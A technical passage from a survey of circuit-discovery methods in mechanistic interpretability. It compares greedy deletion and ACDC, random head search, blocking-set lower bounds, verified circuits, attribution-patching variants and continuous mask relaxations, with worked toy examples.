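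Monotonicity fails when components interfere with one another. Suppose components $a$ and $b$ each add 1 to a score, $c$ subtracts 1, and a circuit needs a score of at least 1 to pass. Component $a$ passes alone but fails together with $c$. A greedy pass in the order $a$, $b$, $c$ keeps $a$ because $b$ and $c$ together score 0, and keeps $b$ because $a$ and $c$ together also score 0. It then deletes $c$ and returns $a$ and $b$, although either would pass alone. The result isn't quasi-minimal, which is why Hadad and colleagues claim only that a single pass visits a quasi-minimal circuit at some stage. A second pass would delete $a$, and a first pass that started with $c$ would leave a single component.

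The heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name can have the same effect as $c$. Requiring a close match with the full model, instead of a high score, does not solve the problem. In the six-node test, which requires an exact match, $v_1$ passes alone but fails when $v_2$ is added.

Hadad and colleagues describe a kind of test that is monotone by construction. The circuit must match the full network on every input in a region, for every combination of stand-in values that the deleted components could take on inputs from that region or a larger one. Restoring a component replaces its stand-in with the value it computes. If the test already covered that value in combination with all the others, the larger circuit can't fail where the smaller one passed.

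This argument needs the possible activations to be closed under concatenation, meaning that if one neuron can take a certain value on one input and a second neuron can take a certain value on another, some single input must produce both values. Two neurons that always respond together violate this condition, because no input activates one without the other.

### ACDC

Greedy deletion is the basis of ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed to automate a search that researchers had been doing by hand. It works on edges, as follows:

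1. The researcher chooses a set of prompts that show the behaviour, a matching set of altered prompts that do not, and a threshold $\tau$.
2. ACDC runs the model on the altered prompts and stores the activations for use as stand-ins.
3. Starting at the output, it takes each edge into the current node in turn and replaces the value on that edge with the stored one.
4. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the full model and the reduced one. If the divergence has risen by less than $\tau$, it deletes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge.
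5. It moves to the next node, working back towards the input, until it has been through the whole graph.

With $D(H)$ for the divergence of the current circuit $H$, the rule is to delete edge $e$ if

$$D(H \setminus e) - D(H) < \tau.$$

A higher threshold $\tau$ generally gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits how much each deletion can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. With $\tau = 0.01$, ACDC can accept a thousand deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.005, for a total increase of 5. So a researcher has to measure the finished circuit's divergence separately. The guarantee for monotone tests also assumes a fixed pass mark, which ACDC doesn't have.

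The order in which ACDC tests edges matters most where components back each other up. If either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, deleting the one tested first has almost no effect, and ACDC then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues work from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones within a layer. They treat the order as a setting the user can change, and report that it affected the results in one of their experiments.

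They tested ACDC on behaviours whose circuits researchers had already worked out. In one, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which were in the earlier circuit, and recovered all five of that circuit's types of component. On the indirect object task, however, ACDC with the logit difference as its measure missed the heads that work against the correct name. With the divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds. Deleting a head that lowers the logit difference improves the score, so a search that keeps only what is needed to maintain the score can remove it.

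Other results also depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly with replacement activations from other prompts, but with zero ablation it recovered the circuits perfectly at any positive threshold. The handmade circuits for the language models are a less certain standard, and Conmy and colleagues warn that they probably include some unnecessary edges and omit some important ones. The circuit for indirect objects has 1,041 edges, so agreement with it doesn't establish that a circuit is minimal.

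Adolfi and colleagues attribute both ACDC's successes and its failures to the fact that it finds quasi-minimal circuits. A quasi-minimal circuit shares several useful properties with minimal ones, but it can contain many components that contribute nothing. It can also match the model on the prompts used in the search but differ from it on others, and its contents can vary with the task and the settings. This explanation fits what Conmy and colleagues found, although interference between components would produce some of the same failures.

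Their hardness result for subset-minimal circuits applies only when circuit size is also limited. They list as an open problem whether a fast method could find a subset-minimal circuit of any size in a multi-layer perceptron. A greedy pass can find one quickly if the test is monotone.

### Random search among heads

ACDC makes its deletions in a fixed order. A search can also sample subsets at random, or use reinforcement learning to choose which subsets to try. *K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) uses random sampling to look for attention heads in Gemma-9B, a language model from Google. MSHC stands for minimum sufficient head circuit, and $K$ is a number of heads that the user sets.

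Their definition differs from the four above. Let $M$ be the set of all heads, and let $S$ be the model's score on a task when only certain heads are active. They look for the smallest set $H$ such that, after the removal of $H$, restoring any $K$ of its heads brings back at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of the lost performance:

$$S\big((M \setminus H) \cup H'\big) \;\ge\; S(B) + \epsilon\,\big(S(M) - S(B)\big) \quad \text{for every } H' \subseteq H \text{ with } |H'| = K.$$

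Here $B$ is a baseline model that lacks a group of important heads. A sufficient set must produce the behaviour alone, but $H$ may be unable to, because the heads outside $H$ stay on throughout. Taken literally, the formula is also too easy to satisfy. Any set of exactly $K$ heads meets it, because restoring all of them gives back the full model. The definition depends on the model doing badly without $H$, a property that Chowdhary and colleagues list separately.

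The search has two stages. The first removes all the heads in a sliding window of five adjacent layers and takes the heads in the quarter of layers that matter most as candidates. The second removes all the candidate heads and restores random groups of them, starting with groups half the size of the candidate set. If the worst of ten random groups leaves the score below the threshold, the search discards that group's heads. Otherwise it halves the group size and continues until groups of $K = 10$ heads all reach the threshold.

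Chowdhary and colleagues also estimate how often sampling would miss a group that the search ought to discard. Suppose a share $\delta$ of the candidates are unimportant, and a group fails if its share of unimportant heads exceeds $\delta_T$. The chance that $N$ samples of $K$ heads all miss is at most

$$e^{-2NK(\delta - \delta_T)^2}.$$

With $N = K = 10$, the bound is about 14 per cent if the two shares differ by 0.1, and about one in 65 million if they differ by 0.3. Ten samples are enough only when there are clearly more unimportant heads than a group can tolerate. Chowdhary and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not have such a clear separation.

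They applied the search to three yes-or-no tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a sum is correct, and whether the answer to a short word problem is correct. They reduced the model's final-layer activations to at most five dimensions, trained a simple classifier on them, and used its accuracy as the score. The score therefore measures how well the activations separate right from wrong examples, and doesn't use the model's own answers.

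Removing the candidate layers reduced the score for sums from 0.99 to 0.55 (guessing would give 0.5). With $\epsilon = 0.25$, a group of ten heads needed to raise the score only to 0.66. The search selected mainly early layers for grammar, both early and middle-to-late layers for word problems, and heads throughout the network for sums.

Over 20 runs, the heads the search selected most often were seldom the same from one task to another. Among a wider group of frequently selected heads, the overlap was about 10 per cent between sums and word problems and 9 per cent between sums and grammar. Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that arithmetic tasks share more of their important heads, but a difference of one percentage point is weak support for this. They attribute the variation in selected heads between runs to several equivalent circuits. The experiments cover one model and one search setting.

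### A lower bound from blocking sets

None of these searches can show how close a circuit is to the minimum size. Hadad and colleagues bound that size using blocking sets, which are sets of components whose ablation prevents any circuit from passing the test. If the test is monotone, it is enough to check that the full network fails without those components, because every circuit that avoids them is contained in the rest of the network.

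Every sufficient circuit must therefore contain at least one member of every blocking set. A set that does this is called a hitting set, and the smallest one is a minimum hitting set. Hadad and colleagues prove that a minimum hitting set of all the blocking sets is a minimum circuit. Likewise, a minimum hitting set of all the sufficient circuits is a smallest blocking set.

In the earlier example, the behaviour needs either both $a$ and $b$ or both $c$ and $d$. No single component is a blocking set, but four pairs are: $a$ with $c$, $a$ with $d$, $b$ with $c$, and $b$ with $d$. No single component appears in all four pairs, so the smallest sets that hit every pair are $\{a, b\}$ and $\{c, d\}$, which are the two minimum circuits.

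The algorithm looks for blocking sets by ablating each component alone, then each pair that doesn't contain a known blocking set, then each such triple. After each size, it computes a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets found so far and tests whether that set is a sufficient circuit. If so, it is a minimum circuit. If not, its size is still a lower bound on the size of a minimum circuit, which has to hit these blocking sets and possibly others. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, but existing solvers can often do it quickly.

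Without monotonicity, the bound can be wrong. In the six-node XOR network, ablating any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ makes the full network fail, so each looks like a blocking set. The algorithm would put all five in the hitting set, find that they pass, and report a minimum of five when the true minimum is one.

### Verified circuits in small vision networks

Hadad and colleagues tried these methods on image networks with 8 to 72 components. They used neural network verification, in which software tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a continuous region. To compare a circuit with its network, they joined the two into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier bounded the difference between their outputs.

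In their main experiment, Hadad and colleagues ran the greedy pass twice on groups of three images, using zero ablation both times. The first version accepted a deletion if the circuit stayed close to the network on the three images. The second accepted it only if the verifier proved this for every image within a small distance of the three. They then checked how many circuits from the first version also met the stricter condition.

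| Network and task | Components | Average size, images only | Average size, verified | Average time, images only | Average time, verified | Images-only circuits that meet the strict condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% |
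| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% |

All the verified circuits meet the strict condition because the search rejects any deletion that the verifier can't certify. The experiment's new findings are how often the ordinary circuits fail that condition, and how much extra time and how many extra neurons are needed to guarantee it. For MNIST, the verified search took about 2,000 times as long and added about three neurons to the average circuit.

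The number of neurons needed for a guarantee depends on how large a region of inputs it covers and how the change in output is measured. When Hadad and colleagues widened the region around the MNIST images fivefold, none of the ordinary circuits met the condition, and the verified ones grew to an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons. The figures in the table come from limiting the change in one output score. When the researchers instead required the circuit to preserve half of the network's margin between the correct class and the runner-up, 73 per cent of the ordinary MNIST circuits met the condition. Those circuits had 5.2 neurons on average, compared with 12.0 for the verified ones.

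Another experiment kept the images fixed and varied the stand-in values. On MNIST, 58 per cent of circuits found with zero ablation and 56 per cent of those found with mean ablation stayed accurate for every stand-in that nearby images could produce. Circuits verified over that whole range were smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation, probably because stand-ins from nearby images disturb the network less than zeros or averages do.

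Hadad and colleagues compared the kinds of minimality on 50 single MNIST images, requiring circuits to be robust to changes in both the images and the stand-ins. Binary search was the fastest method but found the largest circuits. The greedy pass took longer and found smaller ones, some of which matched the lower bound from blocking sets and so were minimum circuits if the test was monotone. No circuit was smaller than its bound, which is consistent with a monotone test but doesn't prove it, because the network might not satisfy the closure condition.

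Searching for blocking sets was the slowest method. The MNIST network has 6,579 sets of up to three neurons, and Hadad and colleagues divided the tests among 14 parallel workers, with a limit of 30 seconds per test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 497,784 sets of up to three.

In a greedy pass over a language model, the time each test takes is a bigger problem than the number of tests. The verified MNIST search took about 18 seconds per neuron, and at that rate one pass over the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small would take less than a week. But that rate is unlikely to hold, because GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, compared with 10,479 in the MNIST network, and proving such properties is NP-hard even for networks built from simple piecewise-linear units. Transformers also contain attention, which is not piecewise linear, and Hadad and colleagues list them among the architectures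 that are still difficult to verify.

Text raises a separate difficulty because it has no obvious counterpart to a small region around an image. A slight change to a token's embedding usually gives a vector that matches no token, so a guarantee for language models would need to describe the inputs it covers differently. Researchers can still run the same searches on a language model with an ordinary test on a list of prompts, and repeated passes will then give a circuit that is locally minimal for those prompts.

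## Scoring components by gradient and keeping the top k

A greedy search runs the model once for every component it tests. This is practical for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but not for the neurons of a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations that a researcher could ablate on a single 1,024-token prompt in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a faster substitute, estimates the effects of all these ablations from three passes through the model.

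### The attribution score

Let $F$ be the behaviour measure, such as the logit difference. Let $z_i$ be a component's activation on the original prompt and $\tilde z_i$ the stand-in that would replace it. A first-order Taylor expansion around $z_i$ gives

$$F(\tilde z_i) \approx F(z_i) + (\tilde z_i - z_i)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}.$$

The last term estimates the effect of the ablation by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient of the behaviour measure. Reversing its sign gives the attribution score, the estimated fall in $F$ when a researcher ablates component $i$:

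$$s_i = (z_i - \tilde z_i)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i}.$$

For example, if ablation changes an activation from $(2, 1)$ to $(0, 2)$ and the gradient is $(0.5, 0.2)$, the score is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. A component with a positive score supports the behaviour, and one with a negative score works against it.

The score $s_i$ is also the slope of $F$ with respect to the component's mask entry $m_i$ at $m_i = 1$, because the masked activation is $m_i z_i + (1 - m_i)\tilde z_i$. Attribution patching assumes that this slope stays the same from $m_i = 1$ to $m_i = 0$. Kramár and colleagues note that engineers had already used similar formulas for pruning, including Michel, Levy and Neubig in their work on attention heads.

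One forward pass on the original prompt gives $z_i$ for every component, and one on the altered prompt gives every $\tilde z_i$. A single backward pass gives every gradient $\partial F / \partial z_i$, because it applies the chain rule layer by layer from $F$ towards the input and computes the gradients at each layer along the way. Each score is then a dot product, which doesn't require another run of the model.

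### Scoring edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). A component's input $x_i$ is the sum of the earlier outputs $y_j$, so a small change in any of them changes $x_i$ by the same amount. The gradient for an edge is therefore the gradient for the whole input at its end, and the score of the edge from $j$ to $i$ is

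$$s_{ji} = (y_j - \tilde y_j)^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

All edges into the same component share one gradient, so a single backward pass computes the gradients needed for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, whereas ACDC runs the model once per edge.

These estimates can be rough. Syed and colleagues compared them with real ablations in a small model that completes Python documentation, and found that the scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true effects. On average, the scores were about twice as large as the true effects. The worst cases involved edges from the embeddings, where the first part of the ablation had a much stronger effect than the rest, so the initial slope was misleading. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the remainder.

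### Selecting the top k

The simplest way to select components is to sort them by score and keep the first $k$. Syed and colleagues sort by absolute score. Sorting by signed score would favour components that support the behaviour, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) note in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that it would give a better-performing circuit. But it would also drop components with a large negative effect, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit.

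A component's score also depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values before or after averaging over prompts. If a component raises $F$ by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, averaging first gives a score of 0. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each prompt first, which gives 1.

When the components are edges, the top $k$ may not form a connected circuit. If the selection includes an edge out of a head but none into it, the head receives only stand-in values and contributes nothing specific to the original prompt. A head with no outgoing edges can't affect the output. Hanna and colleagues delete both kinds of head, and repeat the process because each deletion can disconnect others. On a subject–verb agreement task, this removed every edge from the EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

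One way to avoid dead ends is to build the circuit backwards from the output, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already included. The circuit can still contain heads without inputs. Hanna and colleagues report that their greedy selection procedure gave more faithful circuits than taking the top edges from a sorted list.

### The additivity assumption

Keeping the top $k$ gives the best set if effects add, meaning that ablating several components lowers $F$ by the sum of their separate effects. Kramár and colleagues call this the node additivity assumption, and rely on it for methods that ablate components in groups. If it holds and the scores are accurate, a circuit $C$ scores

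$$F(C) = F(M) - \sum_{i \notin C} s_i,$$

where $F(M)$ is the full model's score. Exchanging a component in the circuit for a higher-scoring one outside it always raises $F(C)$, so no set of $k$ components can beat the $k$ with the highest signed scores.

Ranking by signed score gives the circuit with the highest $F$, which may not be the one closest to the full model. Suppose four components have scores of 5, −3, −2 and 1, and ablating all of them leaves $F = 0$. The full model then has $F = 1$. With $k = 1$, both signed and absolute ranking select the first component, giving a circuit with $F = 5$. Keeping only the last component would match the full model exactly, because the effects of the other three cancel. Absolute ranking minimises the sum of the absolute effects left out, which is an upper limit on the mismatch. This guards against large omissions but doesn't guarantee the closest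 match.

Keeping the top k also requires that the components' effects add up, which can fail even when each score is accurate. Hanna and colleagues point out that even exact effects, measured by ablating one edge at a time, may lead to a worse circuit than ACDC's, because this method scores each edge independently of the others.

### Scores for the OR and AND pairs

The two toy pairs separate these requirements. The OR pair's output $a + b - ab$ has slope $1 - b$ with respect to $a$, and the AND pair's output $ab$ has slope $b$. The slopes with respect to $b$ follow by symmetry.

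| | Each OR component | Each AND component |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the intact model ($a = b = 1$) | 0 | 1 |
| Score at the fully ablated model ($a = b = 0$) | 1 | 0 |
| Average score along the straight path between them | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Size of the smallest sufficient set | 1 | 2 |

On the straight path, both mask entries equal $t$, which goes from 0 to 1. The OR slope averages $\int_0^1 (1 - t)\,dt = 1/2$, and the AND slope averages $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$. Averaging gives every component a positive score, but the scores are the same for both pairs, so they can't be used to tell OR from AND.

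The scores fail to identify the smallest sufficient set because the effects of ablating components one at a time don't add up to the effect of ablating them together. Error in the Taylor expansion isn't the cause. With $b$ fixed, both outputs are linear in $a$, so the score at the intact model is exactly the effect of ablating $a$ alone.

To see what this does to a selection, put both pairs in one model with a fifth, minor component:

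$$F = (a + b - ab) + cd + 0.1e.$$

With $k = 3$, the best set is $c$, $d$ and either $a$ or $b$, which is worth 2. Using scores from the intact model selects $c$, $d$ and $e$, while using scores from the ablated model selects $a$, $b$ and $e$. Each of these sets is worth 1.1. Averaging the scores leaves $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ tied for three places, and breaking the tie at random gives a set worth 2 half the time and 1 otherwise.

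*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* reports the same pattern for gates built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Gradient scores found no OR edges from the intact model and no AND edges from the ablated one. The paper therefore computes both sets of scores and labels an edge AND if it scores high only at the intact model, OR if it scores high only at the ablated one, and ADDER if it scores high at both. This labels the toy pairs correctly, but it misses all four components of the earlier example $ab + cd - abcd$, which score 0 at both ends. Averaging the gradient along the path gives each of them 1/4, which shows that they matter but not which ones belong together.

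### Zero gradients and integrated gradients

The remaining failures come from inaccurate individual scores. The most complete failure occurs when behaviour is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full model. This divergence is at its minimum when the model is intact, so every gradient there, and therefore every score, is 0. Syed and colleagues avoided this problem by using task measures such as the logit difference.

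Saturation has a similar effect on individual components. An attention head computes its weights with a softmax. When only one position's input to the softmax changes, the weight on that position follows an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. If ablation moves $u$ from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is only 0.02.

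Integrated gradients, a method originally designed to measure the importance of a model's inputs, averages the gradient over several points between the two values. With five evenly spaced points, ending at 6, the estimate in this example rises to 0.78. Hanna and colleagues combined the method with edge attribution patching as EAP-IG. They blend the input embeddings $e$ of the original prompt with those of the altered prompt, $\tilde e$, and average the gradient over $R$ blends:

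$$s_{ji} = (y_j - \tilde y_j)^\top \,\frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|_{\tilde e + \frac{r}{R}(e - \tilde e)}.$$

The paper uses $R = 5$, so the gradient calculation takes about five times as much compute. EAP-IG also works with the divergence, since most of the blends are away from the intact model.

On each of six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scores correlated above 0.8 with the effects of real ablations, and more strongly than plain EAP scores did. But EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the true ranking. EAP-IG's ranking was more accurate mainly among the top 50 or so edges, and Hanna and colleagues offer this as the reason EAP-IG's circuits are often more faithful.

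How interactions affect integrated gradients scores depends on the path. Blending the inputs moves all the components together, much like the straight path in the toy models, so part of each interaction is included in the scores but not identified as an interaction. A researcher can instead move one component at a time and let the rest of the computation respond. With enough steps, the average converges on the exact effect of ablating that component, which is 0 for each member of the OR pair. This takes far more compute. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that scoring every head this way on one task would take about 25 days of GPU time for a model with 8 billion parameters.

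### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues focus on important components that receive low scores. Researchers can catch unimportant components with high scores by actually ablating the top-ranked ones, but they may never test a component far down the list. Kramár and colleagues' method, AtP\*, adds two fixes to attribution patching.

The first fix corrects for saturated attention. A head computes its attention weights by comparing vectors called queries and keys. AtP\* inserts the altered query or key, recalculates the weights exactly, and uses the linear approximation only for the rest of the network. In the example above, it would use the true drop of 0.88 in the attention weight. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

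The second, GradDrop, addresses cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop recomputes the score for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to 0, then combines the absolute values. If the indirect effect passes through a single layer, blocking the gradient there gives a score of 1, so the component no longer looks negligible.

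GradDrop needs about one extra backward pass per layer, or roughly half that with shared calculations. Kramár and colleagues found it less useful when effects are averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. In one test on Pythia-12B, an open language model, two of the three most serious omissions that GradDrop corrected were neurons with direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation doesn't explain why it was missed.

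AtP\* still estimates the effect of ablating one component at a time. GradDrop can partly reveal a backup that compensates for the loss of an earlier component, because dropping the gradient through the backup's layer removes that compensation from the estimate. It doesn't help with two parallel components that saturate the same later unit, because the gradient at that unit is 0 whichever other layer it drops. Kramár and colleagues also ablate random groups of the low-ranked components to estimate how large an effect they might have missed, but this estimate is unbiased only if the components don't interact.

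### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of the attribution score but replace the gradient. Their coefficients come from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a network's output back through the layers according to rules chosen for each type of operation. Many of these rules are designed to keep the total credit the same from one layer to the next. For transformers, the main ones are:

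- in layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, treat the divisor as a constant;
- in the GELU activation function, $x\,\Phi(x)$, treat the factor $\Phi(x)$ as a constant;
- in attention, treat the attention weights as constants;
- where the network multiplies two signals, give each half the credit.

The GELU rule shows how this can help. At $x = -0.75$, GELU is near its minimum, so its gradient is almost 0 even though its output is −0.17. The rule instead uses $\Phi(-0.75) \approx 0.23$ as the coefficient, which gives the exact change in output if ablation sets $x$ to 0, but not if it sets $x$ to another value.

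RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass, like attribution patching. On the indirect object task, its scores for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the effects of real ablations, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. But a backward pass that treats attention weights as constants can't measure the effect that the S-Inhibition Heads have by redirecting the attention of later heads.

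RelP does not distinguish the AND pair from the OR pair either. If it splits the credit for the product $ab$ equally between the two factors, the slope with respect to $a$ becomes $b/2$ for the AND pair and $1 - b/2$ for the OR pair. Every component then scores 1/2 in the intact model, the same as with integrated gradients.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error in attribution patching to the network after the component. They found that the curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the scores with the local curvature made them much worse. Zhang and Wang instead add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With $\delta_i = \tilde z_i - z_i$ and $H_{ii}$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ with respect to the component's activation,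 the estimated change is

$$\delta_i^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\, \delta_i.$$

A second backward pass, through the first term, gives the correction without computing the whole matrix, but each component needs its own pass. The correction reduced the error for the five most important components in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was the indirect object task on Pythia-410M, where the correction raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent because the ablation moved the activations too far for a quadratic approximation. Dividing the ablation into five steps and correcting each one brought the error down to 18 per cent. The saturated attention weight has the same problem. A single correction raises the estimated drop from 0.02 to only 0.10, when the true drop is 0.88.

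To save computing time, Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the components with a poor reliability score, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. But computing that score already requires the correction, so this saves time only if the flagged components then go through the slower multi-step version.

The correction accounts for curvature in a component's effect as its own activation changes, but it leaves out the mixed terms $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$, which describe how ablating one component changes the effect of ablating another. In the toy pairs, the only nonzero second-order terms are mixed, so the correction changes nothing. The second derivative with respect to $a$ alone is 0 in both pairs, while the mixed derivative is −1 for the OR pair and 1 for the AND pair. Zhang and Wang point out that the mixed terms don't affect the ranking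 of individual components, but a ranking is not enough to choose a set.

They estimate that measuring all the mixed terms takes computation on the order of the square of the number of components. It can take less, because one backward pass through the slope for $m_i$ gives its derivatives with respect to every other mask entry. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, 144 such passes per prompt would cover every pair. But sorting would no longer be enough to select the components. Choosing the best $k$ from a table of pairwise effects is NP-hard, because the table can encode the clique problem. The table would also miss interactions that only appear among three or more components.

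*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* criticises scoring components independently because this overlooks how they behave together. It instead tests training one mask over all the components, so that the gradient for each mask entry depends on the current values of the others.

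## Replacing on-off choices with continuous masks

Gradient descent trains a mask by changing its entries in small steps, which is impossible if each entry can only be 0 or 1. The on-off choices must therefore be replaced with continuous values.

### Fractional masks with an L1 penalty

The simplest relaxation allows each $m_i$ to be any number from 0 to 1, so the activation $m_i z_i + (1 - m_i)\tilde z_i$ can be a blend of the real value and the stand-in. The objective is

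$$L(m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i, \qquad 0 \le m_i \le 1.$$

The second term is an L1 penalty, equal to $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the mask entries. If every entry is zero or one, this is $\lambda$ times the number of components kept, as in the penalty form of the search problem. The term penalizes fractional masks too little, because a component kept at 0.1 adds only $0.1\lambda$ even though its signal still reaches the rest of the network.

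A fractional mask can give a lower objective than any mask of zeros and ones. Suppose there is one component with mask $m$, and the objective is the loss $(1 - m)^2$ plus a size penalty $\lambda m$. With $\lambda = 1.8$, an on-off search would remove the component, because the objective is 1.8 with it and 1 without it. But the relaxed objective is lowest at $m = 0.1$, where it is $0.81 + 0.18 = 0.99$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, an on-off search would keep the component, giving an objective of 0.4, while the relaxed objective is lowest at $m = 0.8$, where it is 0.36.

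Layer normalisation can let the mask use even smaller entries without changing the model's output, because it divides the residual stream by roughly its own size. Suppose the stream contains a useful signal of size 3 and unrelated content of size 4, at right angles. After normalisation, the signal has size $3/5 = 0.6$. If the mask scales both contributions to a tenth, the signal's normalised size is $0.3/0.5$, which is also 0.6, so the output stays the same while the penalty falls by 90 per cent. This works only when the mask also shrinks or removes most of the other content in the stream. If only the signal shrinks, its normalised size falls to $0.3/\sqrt{0.3^2 + 4^2}$, or about 0.07.

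Saturation has a similar effect. In the earlier example, ablation lowers an attention weight from 0.998 to 0.119, but a mask entry of 0.6 lowers it only to 0.94.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, warn that under such penalties the entries tend to settle at whatever size minimizes the loss, without going to 0 or 1. An L0 penalty avoids this by adding the same amount to the loss for every entry that isn't exactly 0. But its slope is 0 everywhere except at 0, where it jumps, so it gives gradient descent no information.

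### Treating each entry as a coin flip

Another relaxation keeps every mask binary and makes the choice random. Each component $i$ has a keep-probability $p_i$, and each $m_i$ is an independent coin flip that comes up 1 with that probability. The objective becomes an average over random circuits:

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p}\big[L(m)\big] + \lambda \sum_i p_i.$$

*Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) used this form for pruning. The penalty is now $\lambda$ times the expected number of components kept, which has a useful gradient everywhere.

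If all the other probabilities stay fixed, $J$ is a straight line in $p_i$, because it is a weighted average of two numbers: its value when component $i$ is always in and its value when $i$ is always out. The slope is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p_i} = \mathbb{E}[L \mid m_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[L \mid m_i = 0] + \lambda.$$

Raising $p_i$ is worthwhile when keeping the component lowers the average loss by more than $\lambda$.

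A straight line on an interval is lowest at one of its ends. So from any set of probabilities, you can move $p_1$ to 0 or 1 without raising $J$, then $p_2$, and so on until every entry is binary. Starting from probabilities that minimize $J$, this gives an equally good mask of zeros and ones, so the minimum of $J$ equals the minimum of the original on-off problem. In the example above, the expected loss is $1 - p$ instead of $(1 - m)^2$, and the best choices are $p = 0$ for $\lambda = 1.8$ and $p = 1$ for $\lambda = 0.4$, as an on-off search would find.

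The two minima are equal, so minimising $J$ can't be easier than solving the original problem. The difficulty now comes from the shape of $J$, which is linear in each probability separately but not in all of them together, because it contains products such as $p_1 p_2$. This makes $J$ generally non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a point that is better than its neighbours but worse than some distant mask.

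### Gradient descent on the OR and AND pairs

The two toy pairs are small enough to work out in full. Let $p$ and $q$ be the keep-probabilities of the two components, and let the loss again be 1 minus the output. The OR pair fails only when both components are absent, so

$$J_{\text{OR}} = (1-p)(1-q) + \lambda(p+q), \qquad \frac{\partial J_{\text{OR}}}{\partial p} = q - (1 - \lambda).$$

The slope for $q$ is the same with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. Both slopes are 0 at $p = q = 1 - \lambda$, which is a saddle point. $J$ rises from there if the two probabilities move in the same direction and falls if they move in opposite directions.

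If $p$ and $q$ start out equal and the gradients are exact, they stay equal and converge on the saddle. With $\lambda = 0.2$, that means keeping each component 80 per cent of the time, for a total of 0.36, compared with 0.2 for keeping just one. But each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies any difference between $p$ and $q$ by $1 + \eta$, so at a rate of 0.1 a gap of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in about 49 steps. One probability then goes to 1 and the other to 0. In practice, the first small difference comes from noise in the sampled masks and prompts, so which component is kept depends on that noise and may change from run to run.

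The AND pair succeeds only when both components are present, so

$$J_{\text{AND}} = 1 - pq + \lambda(p+q), \qquad \frac{\partial J_{\text{AND}}}{\partial p} = \lambda - q.$$

Here each probability rises only if the other is above $\lambda$. As with the on-off penalty, keeping both components is best when $\lambda$ is below 1/2. But if $p$ and $q$ both start below $\lambda$, they both fall, and each decrease makes the other fall faster. With $\lambda = 0.4$ and both probabilities starting at 0.3, gradient descent ends with an empty circuit and a total of 1, although keeping both would give 0.8. With small steps, gradient descent keeps both components if the starting values sum to more than $2\lambda$ and removes both if they sum to less.

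### Choosing the starting values

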